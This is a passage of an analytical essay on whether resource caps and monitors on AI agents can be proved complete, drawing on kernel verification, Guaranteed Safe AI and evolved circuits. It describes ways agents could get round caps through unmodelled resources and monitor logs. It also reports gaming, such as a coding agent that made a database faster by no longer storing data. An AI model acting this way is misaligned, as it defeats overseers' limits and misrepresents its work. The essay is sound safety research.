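The company has to know F, or at least an upper bound on it. An unspecified function was enough for the proof about time protection. Here, a proof that left F unspecified would show that the effect depends only on the listed resources, but not that the effect is small.

F also has to allow for the most effective use any agent could find for the resources. The agent comparing suppliers could use one of its 1,000 network requests to fetch a price list or to publish the company's customer records. A ceiling high enough to cover both may be too high to reassure anyone, even if the theorem is true.

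### An example with three variables

Consider a system with three whole numbers, x, y and z, which all start at 0. At each step the agent adds 1 to one of them. The agent's effect is

E = x + y + 10z.

For the agent comparing suppliers, x might be dollars spent, y network requests and z favours from employees. The cap lists only x, with a limit of 3, and y, with a limit of 2. A monitor blocks any step that would exceed either limit, so the compliance theorem holds.

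The completeness theorem does not hold, because the agent can leave the counters x and y at 0 and add 1 to z four times, which produces an effect of 40. Each further step adds another 10, without limit. No value of F(0, 0) is therefore high enough, and the designers can't fix this by choosing a more generous function of x and y.

They can fix this by adding z to the list with a limit of 1. Completeness then holds with F(x, y, z) = x + y + 10z, and the largest possible effect is 3 + 2 + 10 = 15.

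But suppose the real system has a fourth variable, w, that nobody has noticed, and the effect is x + y + 10z + 100w. A single step that adds 1 to w produces an effect of 100 while all three counters read 0. The proof covers only x, y and z and would be the same whether or not w exists, so its success isn't evidence that w doesn't exist.

| Variables in the model | Variables with limits | Compliance | Completeness | Largest effect in the model |
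|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y | x, y | Holds | Holds | 5 |
| x, y, z | x, y | Holds | Fails | No limit |
| x, y, z | x, y, z | Holds | Holds | 15 |
| x, y, z, w | x, y, z | Holds | Fails | No limit |

Designers who had never thought of z would be in the first row. They could prove both theorems and would calculate a largest effect of 5. If z is in the model but not on the list, the attempt to prove completeness fails, and the failure leads them to z, much as failed proof steps led the seL4 team to channels. If z is also missing from the model, no proof step fails, as with the forgotten register.

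### How to measure an effect

In the example, a formula defines the effect. Researchers have looked for a definition that would work for real AI systems, mostly to penalise large effects, not to prove a cap complete. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei and colleagues, considered penalising an agent's empowerment. Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and what it later observes, so it is the capacity of a channel whose inputs are the agent's actions.

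The paper concedes that the idea would not quite work, because empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls its surroundings, not how much it changes them. If somebody writes down everything an agent does, the agent has maximum empowerment even if the notes have no consequences. A switch with two positions gives an agent at most one bit of empowerment, even if it controls a power station. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that empowerment can change abruptly depending on how far ahead one looks, and that this choice is arbitrary. It discusses alternatives that measure changes in features of the world or in the set of reachable states, and proposes one based on the agent's ability to pursue the correct objective.

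Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed giving an AI the goal

U = u − μR,

where u is its task, R is a penalty for its impact and μ is the weight of the penalty. One version of R compares the world if the AI is switched on (X) with the world if it is not (¬X):

R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|,

where V is a long list of measurements and the maximum is over all the values they could take. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. To constrain a very capable AI, they think the list would need millions or even billions of entries.

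Such a list is enough if every large effect disturbs something on it, even if the list omits the resource that the AI uses. Designers who had never thought of w might still have listed something that w affects. This kind of completeness is weaker, but nobody has proved it either. The AI also calculates the penalty itself, from its own predictions.

Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that an AI may think of a loophole that people cannot, and that several AIs that each have a low impact could have a large one together, a problem Gligor had found with covert channels. They have a remedy for the second problem but call it a patch, and write that patching an idea ends "when we can no longer think of reasons it is unsafe", rather than when the idea is safe.

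### What current caps prove

Work published in 2026 on limiting agents' resources is about compliance. The most explicit theorem is from Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, who collected 63 confirmed incidents of agents overspending and wrote a small software library to prevent them. Before each call to a model, the library reserves an upper estimate of the cost, and it refuses the call if the remaining budget is too small. If rᵢ is the amount reserved for call i, cᵢ the actual charge and B₀ the initial budget, the theorem is

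Σ cᵢ ≤ Σ rᵢ ≤ B₀.

It has five assumptions:

- the estimate of input tokens is never too low;
- no budget is large enough to cause an overflow;
- the provider never bills for more output tokens than the caller allowed;
- the reported charges are not lower than the real ones;
- prices stay the same during the session.

The proof of binary search went wrong because of an unstated assumption about overflow, which Khan's theorem includes in its list of assumptions. The theorem's assumption about output tokens is false for some current models. As reasoning models work through a problem, they produce hidden tokens that providers bill for but the caller's limit does not cover. Khan therefore excludes such models from the theorem. Their hidden tokens show that a cap can list a resource and still miss part of it.

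The theorem is about an abstract machine, and Khan leaves open whether it holds for the compiled program. In 160 test runs with real models, no agent exceeded its budget, but a simple counter using the same cost estimates did equally well with a single agent. The library helps when several agents share a budget. In that setting, a carelessly written program overspent in all 30 trials, whereas the compiler rejects the same mistake in a program that uses the library. The library treats a budget as an object that programs cannot copy, and Khan cites seL4's capabilities as a precedent.

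An agent might also try to get around its cap by delegating work to other agents with their own budgets. Ye and Tan rule this out with a conservation law that requires the agents' total use of each resource to stay within the original budget. In 50 trials, the budgets their system handed out never added up to more than the total. But the law covers only agents with contracts, and the employee who runs a comparison on her own machine has no such contract.

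*Bounded Autonomy* limits tokens but assumes that nobody has compromised the host program and that the agent can't bypass the gateway its requests pass through. It excludes "unobservable external side effects" from its threat model.

These exclusions are reasonable for software meant to control costs. If the only effect that matters is the bill, the cap is trivially complete, because the bill is on the list. Completeness becomes difficult when someone relies on the same cap to limit every kind of harm.

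### Proofs about the world

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that mathematical proof is the only way to guarantee control of a very capable AI. They propose hardware that runs a program only if the program comes with a proof that it meets a specification. Some of their examples are resource caps. For instance, chips could need a steady supply of digital tokens to keep working, which would let a regulator slow down or stop an AI.

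For the world model, they assume that people can precisely model physical, digital and social systems as formal systems, which is a very strong assumption. They would also like proofs that a device will detect every physically possible attack, which is a completeness claim about physics. They know that hardware can have hidden behavior, and mention a malicious chip design in which a concealed capacitor eventually gives an attacker access.

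Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a capable AI may find. This is a reason to distrust systems without proofs, but it does not address attacks on systems that had them. They mention seL4 only as an example of what people can verify with enormous effort.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches that each have three parts: a world model, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI against both. Its definition requires the world model to include all potential future effects relevant to the specification. Completeness is therefore a condition the world model must meet, and the verifier does not prove it.

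Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that manages a data centre and has to comply with legal caps on computing. Its world model includes isolation between the customers who share the machines. Timing channels and Rowhammer both undermine such isolation, though the example doesn't mention this. Elsewhere they draw a comparison with hardware security, writing that attackers have broken some formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. The review they cite is about Rowhammer, but the best-known Rowhammer attacks were on systems that are not formally verified, such as Linux. One remedy they describe is Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to extend the proofs to the physics of processors, memory and sensors.

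### Does the model have to be exact?

Dalrymple and colleagues allow the world model to be inexact, but where it is uncertain, it should overestimate what could happen. For human behaviour, it could include a set of possible responses, and the verifier would have to show that the AI is safe whichever one occurs. A model of the employee could include her ignoring the agent's message, doing as it asks or forwarding it to the entire company, without predicting which.

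The touched-address sets in the work on time protection follow the same principle, although that work does not make the comparison. But a model can allow too much. If it lets the employee do anything a person with a computer could do, there is no useful limit on the agent's effect. If it excludes some of her possible responses, somebody has to justify excluding them.

They also suggest taking the model's own unreliability into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, an AI that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

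(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Over 1,000 steps, this is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The result depends heavily on ε, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate the probability that a model lacks a variable nobody has thought of.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone will soon have a world model good enough for strong guarantees. Dickson cites the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, as an example. Engineers had verified that bugs in the lander's software would not make it fail, but they had proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk to software.

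Living things are much harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people could require simulating a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects similarly in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, comparing the biology required to a thousand years of progress. Dickson adds that even with a perfect model, one would need detailed data about the starting conditions and a way to confirm that the physical machine is the one the proof describes.

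A reader of Dickson's post objected that the proposals include much narrower goals, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The objection is fair, and such a machine would need no simulated body. But it is an example of compliance, because someone has listed the pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose an AI that would check whether a DNA sequence's risk of any harmful application is below a set bound, and that check requires completeness.

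Omohundro replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that people should design systems to be verifiable, and that the fundamental physics of everyday life is already known. However, the laws of physics do not describe what is in a particular office. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that even a perfect model of physics would not determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

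Another comment on the same post comes close to stating the completeness problem. A program might send a series of innocent-looking requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. Proving that the program behaves as intended would not rule this out. To rule it out, the proof would have to cover every way the program's actions could harm the rest of the world.

Another commenter pointed out that a hostile AI could work outside the protected infrastructure. Omohundro agreed that this was potentially a huge problem. He explained that his long-term designs require all AIs to run on a single proven infrastructure, which is itself a completeness assumption.

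The defenders' main reply is that the model need not be exact, nor the guarantee absolute. Martinez Suñe notes that a specification can include probabilities of harm, so the approach does not require a zero failure rate. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also think that if an AI can plan reliably enough to be dangerous, an adequate world model must be possible. This may be true, but it could be that only the AI has such a model and people cannot check it.

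*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply from the approach's defenders, presents it as suitable for AI systems that could exploit human psychology. One commenter asked how anyone would construct a model that reliably overestimates what human psychology allows, which is the problem with the employee. Another thought such models infeasible, and added that monitoring an AI while it runs would be pointless if its designers had a guarantee. Monitoring still makes sense, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right and a monitor can detect signs that it is wrong, though only signs that its sensors pick up.

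A conservative model doesn't have to be exact, as the defenders say, but a model can overestimate the effect of every variable it contains and still leave one out. In the three-variable example, doubling every term in the formula would raise the ceiling from 15 to 30, but one step in w, the omitted variable, would still produce an effect of 100.

### What the methods from security would require

Security researchers have dealt with hidden channels by listing them, relying on a contract with the hardware's designers, or measuring what remains and tolerating a small amount. The AI papers do not propose these methods for AI agents, so applying them there is an extrapolation from the security literature.

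To list everything the cap must cover, analysts would need a description of the agent's surroundings in which every route to a large effect passes through a named variable. They would then have to check each of the agent's possible actions against each variable, as in Kemmerer's matrix. The actions may be as hard to describe as the variables. A file system has a fixed set of operations with defined results, whereas the result of sending a message depends on its wording and on who reads it.

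A contract would replace the list with a promise that anything through which the agent could have a large effect is either closed to it or can be reset. A company can give an agent its own computer and restore the disk after each task, but it can't make an employee forget a message. Someone would also have to be able to make that promise, as a chip's designers can for their chip. Omohundro's single infrastructure would be an attempt to give an agent's surroundings such a designer.

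Measurement would require a unit of effect, a threshold below which an effect is acceptable, and some reason to think that the tests come close to the worst case. The American criteria could set thresholds in bits per second because a small leak usually does little harm, and analysts can calculate how long a secret will last. The switch at the power station transmits only one bit, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the switch controls. A threshold for agents would therefore have to limit the largest single effect, and showing that an agent stays below it in every run would again require the completeness theorem.

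## How far does the comparison between kernels and AI agents hold?

A variable missing from the model does harm only if the agent uses it. Experiments with evolutionary algorithms suggest that an agent might find and use an obscure resource even without understanding it. An evolutionary algorithm starts with random designs, tests each one, and makes slightly altered copies of those that score best, over many generations. The algorithm contains no information about how the designs work, yet some of the resulting designs have depended on things the experimenters had not taken into account.

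### Circuits that used more than their wiring

The best-known case is in Thompson (1997), *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. He gave the evolutionary algorithm 100 cells in a corner of a chip that software can rewire. Each design was a string of 1,800 bits that determined what every cell did and how it connected to its neighbours. The task would have been trivial with a clock, but many people thought it impossible for this circuit, which had no clock and whose cells react in a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones vary.

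Each generation had 50 designs, and the algorithm tested each one on the real chip for five seconds. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit made no visible errors.

Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. Only about half of the cells and wires lay on a path to the output. He also had a program pick cells at random and fix each one at a constant value, releasing it if the circuit got worse. This left 32 cells that had to stay free, some of which had no path to the output. One of these cells sent its result nowhere, but fixing it degraded the circuit severely. Thompson suggests that such cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

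The chip's makers designed its cells to act as logic gates, which send a 0 or a 1 along wires. That description is accurate only because engineers avoid the many ways of connecting gates that would make it false. The algorithm did not avoid them, so the description no longer fitted, and a proof based on it would have wrongly treated the unconnected cells as irrelevant.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady alternating signal, from ten transistors and no capacitors. Half of his 20 runs succeeded. But some circuits scored well even though an oscilloscope showed that they were not oscillating steadily. Part of the score rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise. These circuits seem to have picked up radio signals from nearby computers and amplified them, and the signals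 were stable enough during the two-millisecond test to score well. The aerial was the circuit board's metal tracks, connected to a switch that was open and so should have carried no signal. In many of these circuits, the output voltage rose when somebody held a hand close by.

In earlier experiments, Layzell's circuits had relied on the oscilloscope he was using to measure them, which gave the current a path to ground. When he unplugged it, the circuit stopped working. Some of the oscillators stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby workbench was disconnected. The software that monitors an AI agent is also part of its surroundings. If that software keeps a log that other people read, every request the agent makes is also a message to them, as the bill was in Lampson's example.

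### A processor limit and a disabled gripper

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of unexpected results from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms. One story is about GenProg, a tool that evolves repaired versions of faulty programs. The experimenters in one project capped the processor time each program could use, to avoid runaway computation. GenProg then produced programs that slept forever. They never finished, but they complied with the cap because a sleeping program uses no processor time.

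In another story, a team disabled a robot's gripper so that it could not open or close, expecting the arm to push a small box around a table but not pick it up. The algorithm found a way to strike the box that forced the gripper's fingers open and wedged the box between them, so the arm could still grip without the controls the team had removed.

In a third story, the memory that ran out belonged to the program's opponents. The program was an evolved player in a student tournament of five-in-a-row on an infinite board, and it often made a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their record of the board to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, which lost them the game.

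Lehman and colleagues chose these stories from 90 submissions, which people sent in because they were surprising, so the stories do not show how often such things happen. The hidden dependences were also fragile. Thompson's circuit made occasional errors when he warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening, and its score fell by about 7% when he moved it to another part of the same chip. But after 100 more generations there, the algorithm had recovered a perfect score.

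An AI agent differs from these algorithms in ways that could make it either better or worse at finding unmodeled resources. Thompson's algorithm had about 200,000 trials before its circuit worked, each scored immediately, and an agent comparing suppliers has no comparable series of trials. But the agent can reason about people and computers, which the algorithm could not do. Current agents do sometimes reach a target by sacrificing something the target left out. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database faster by no longer storing the data.

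### A narrow interface to an open world

Unlike a kernel's system calls, an agent's messages have no specified effects. A 100-character message of only letters and spaces can take about 10¹⁴³ forms. Nobody could check the consequences of each, even if every reader were perfectly predictable.

However, an agent doesn't need to be able to send messages. Suppose the agent comparing suppliers reads five price lists and returns a number from 1 to 5, and the company's own software then places the order. The software rejects any other answer. The designers can work out what happens in all five cases and prove that there are no others.

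Research on simulated evolution supports the idea that a narrow interface restricts what a search can find. Taylor (2003), in *Sensor Evolution in Artificial Systems*, observes that organisms in most such simulations can evolve only the ways of interacting with their environment that the designer provided. Bird and Layzell think this is unavoidable, because whoever writes a simulation has to specify every possible interaction in advance. In their view, a radio could evolve in Layzell's experiment because the circuits were physical and the air around them contained signals that nobody had specified.

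But a simulation's code may permit more than its author intended. One simulator in Lehman and colleagues' collection used larger time steps for small creatures to save computation. The algorithm produced creatures of only a few cells, which sank into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed them back out, which moved them quickly across the ground. The company's ordering software could have a similar bug in how it handles the number 4.

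The agent that returns a single number also runs on a computer, so it might pass data to another program through a shared cache or change another program's memory through Rowhammer. To rule this out, the company would need a kernel that isolates programs more completely than seL4's proofs guarantee. The cap on a very narrow agent therefore depends on an actual kernel.

The kernel's own interface also includes more than its system calls. Programs on one processor can affect each other through heat, which no system call controls. Thompson's circuit had one input and one output, but its behaviour also depended on the temperature of the room. A model includes a finite number of ways for a system to interact with its surroundings, but the number may not be finite in the physical system.

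The narrow agent is also much less useful. It can't ask a supplier whether a price includes delivery unless the company lets it write messages. Designers can therefore make completeness easier to prove by letting the agent do less, but completeness is hardest to prove for the agents that companies most want.

### Surroundings that nobody designed

Time protection relies on a contract with the chip's designers, who can honour it by changing the chip. An AI agent may deal with markets, suppliers and employees, which nobody can redesign in the same way.

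People do design parts of an agent's surroundings, though. The company can rebuild its ordering software so that every order needs a manager's approval, or put the agent on a computer with no outside connection. Thompson points out that human engineers always divide a system into parts and limit how the parts can affect one another, because they could not otherwise predict what the whole would do. A company could build a small, restricted environment for its agent in the same way, and prove that nothing the agent does has a large effect inside it.

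The proof would cover only that environment, which the company designed. It would not cover the manager, who reads the agent's words when it requests approval. The company could limit what the agent can communicate by showing her only a supplier's name and a price and letting her answer only "yes" or "no", but she would then have less information for judging whether the order was sensible.

Chips and economies do differ, although the contract is still mostly a goal for chips too. For an office, it isn't even clear what the contract would have to contain.

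### Small leaks and small resources

In one respect, a kernel that keeps secrets has to meet a stricter standard than a resource cap. A few dozen bits may be enough to reveal a password, and noninterference fails if even one bit gets through. A cap is meant to prevent large effects, so it could tolerate many small omissions. Leaving the office printer's electricity off the agent's list, for example, would do the company little harm.

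This is a genuine advantage, but it requires knowing that the omitted resource is small. Suppose that each unit of a resource adds at most e to the agent's effect and that the agent can obtain at most N units. The total is then at most

e × N.

If e is 0.01 and N is 100, the resource can add only 1 to an effect that the cap already allows to reach 15. If N is a million, it can add 10,000. The designers can do this calculation for the printer, but not for a resource that nobody has thought of, because they know neither its e nor its N.

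Testing may not reveal the total either. When Thompson's program fixed certain cells in one corner of the circuit, each made too little difference for the program to detect, but the circuit was noticeably worse once it had fixed all of them. He had to find these cells by hand, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. An agent's testers could similarly dismiss a hundred small effects one by one and overlook their combined size.

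The advantage is greatest when one constraint limits every omitted resource. An agent that runs for two hours on an isolated computer can do only a limited amount with any resource it finds there, listed or not. But that limit comes from the isolation, which needs its own justification.

### Resources that appear later

A chip does not gain new circuits after it leaves the factory, so a correct description of it stays correct, apart from wear and damage, whereas an agent's surroundings change all the time. If a supplier opened an online service that let any customer hire a van, the company's list of resources would be out of date even though nobody had made a mistake.

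Bird and Layzell describe a simple device that illustrates this problem. In 1958 Gordon Pask placed electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution, where threads of iron grew along the paths that carried the most current and dissolved elsewhere. He increased the current supply whenever the device responded as he wished. After about half a day, the device could tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone, and he grew another version that could detect magnetism, though he had built no part for either purpose. Bird and Layzell argue that anyone modelling such a device would have to keep changing the model's number of dimensions, because the device changes what it can respond to.

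The contrast with chips is weaker over longer periods. New prefetchers undermined constant-time code, and denser memory allowed bits to flip at greater distances, so proofs about software also need rechecking when the hardware changes. A company could similarly claim that its cap is complete only for a particular agent, task and week. It would have to renew the claim regularly, and someone would have to notice when a change mattered.

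Something can also become a resource without any change in the surroundings. Bird and Layzell give the example of a bone that supported the gills in early fish, later propped up the jaw, and in mammals carries sound through the middle ear. Similarly, a shared calendar may be harmless for years until an agent finds a use for it. If designers listed only the resources the current agent can exploit, they would have to redo the list for each more capable model.

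### Every behaviour the model allows

The best reason for comparing agents with kernels is that a true completeness theorem would not have to change with each new AI model. Kernel security theorems and a completeness theorem for an agent's resource cap both cover every behaviour their formal models allow. The seL4 team did not have to predict what malicious programs would try, and a completeness theorem would apply equally to a clumsy agent and a brilliant one. If the theorem held for the real system, the agent could not exceed the ceiling on its effect, however intelligent it was.

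Tests cannot offer this, so anyone who worries about agents that are cleverer than their testers has good reason to want a theorem.

An agent's intelligence matters again if the formal model omits a resource, because the theorem does not restrict how the agent uses that resource, and a better search is more likely to find it. The evolved radio came from random changes and a scoring rule, so even a search with little intelligence can find an omitted resource.

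The two cases differ mainly in how they describe what the program or agent acts on. A user program can issue any sequence of instructions, and an agent can send any sequence of characters. Both sets of sequences are huge but easy to define, and proofs routinely deal with such sets. A manual defines the result of each instruction, but for the agent, somebody has to describe how everyone and everything that receives its characters could respond. The comparison therefore works well until the agent's output leaves the company's software, and offers much less guidance after that.

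### What cheaper proofs change

Machine-checked proofs now take much less time to produce. In October 2026, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which had filled about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory whose members built the platform for the project, reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude took 11 days to produce a checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. Earlier, 15 people had spent six years on a checked proof of one theorem that the classification relies on. Han (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* ("AI writes nearly a million lines of code to take on the checking of an enormous proof") that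 a Chinese-led team using AI proved that theorem and three others in about seven months.

Proofs about software have become cheaper too. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents to verify the code behind the Signal messaging service down to the machine instructions. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. (DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* by Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), gives the figure as over three million.)

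Those 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines taken on trust, which specify the security properties and describe how the processor behaves. Lean checks the proof, but people have to judge whether the trusted lines specify the right properties and describe the processor accurately. VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists side-channel attacks and key generation among the things the proof does not cover. seL4's confidentiality proofs, including the one Proofcraft finished in August 2026, have a similar gap.

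Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from constructing proofs to specifying and modelling systems and choosing the right assumptions. They write for a company that sells this kind of work, but the Signal proof supports their conclusion. Compliance should therefore become easy to prove, because a monitor that adds up tokens and refuses requests is a small program compared with Signal's code.

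Axiom's theorem proves that a list is complete, so it shows what a proof of completeness needs. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem proves that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. Mathematicians found the first five exceptions in the 1860s and 1870s and the other 21 from 1965 onward, so the long gap between discoveries did not mean that the list was complete.

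The list of groups could be proved complete because the definition of a group determines what could belong on it. If a group that fits the definition were missing, the theorem would be false and could not be proved. A resource cap has this protection only for the variables in its model. There is no agreed definition of what an agent could use as a resource outside the model, and writing proofs faster does not provide one.

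Even in mathematics, checking the statement can now be harder than checking the proof. According to Xena, Axiom's theorem rests on around 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and nobody is known to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptions. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. The designers of a resource cap can't rely on this kind of evidence, because leaving a resource out of the model makes their theorem easier to prove. People may also credit a proof with more than it establishes. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main result, although OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

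### Faster searches for flaws

AI also makes mistakes easier to find. Translating the classification into Lean exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments, which Axiom's team had to resolve. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny of Anthropic asked an AI model to write a formal description of a software kit for building agents, and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Designers could use the same method to look for resources missing from a cap, by asking an AI model how an agent might have a large effect without moving any counter. They could then add any missing resources this reveals to the cap.

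An agent that finds software bugs quickly has more resources than its predecessor had in the same environment with the same tools. A bug in another company's server, for example, is an unmodeled resource for any agent that can reach the server and recognise the bug. A cap could perhaps ignore such bugs when finding them took an expert several weeks, but Anthropic's researchers write that AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in most software.

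Designers have some advantages over the agent. They can start looking for omissions before it does, inspect their own systems from the inside, and permanently close whatever they find. But they have to find every omission that could have a large effect, while the agent needs to find only one. Even when an AI-assisted search finds nothing more, a different search or a different model might.

The outlook is better for kernels. Alcides Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that the company Harmonic now uses an AI agent to verify hardware as well as software. A processor core is a finite circuit, so if proofs became easy to produce, they could establish whether a reset instruction clears every relevant part of it, for any chip whose design is available to the provers. Easier proving might also speed up the unfinished proof that seL4 prevents timing channels. An agent's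 monitor, its tools and the machine it runs on could benefit in the same way, because each has a design to prove things about, but an employee who might lend the agent her computer has no such design.
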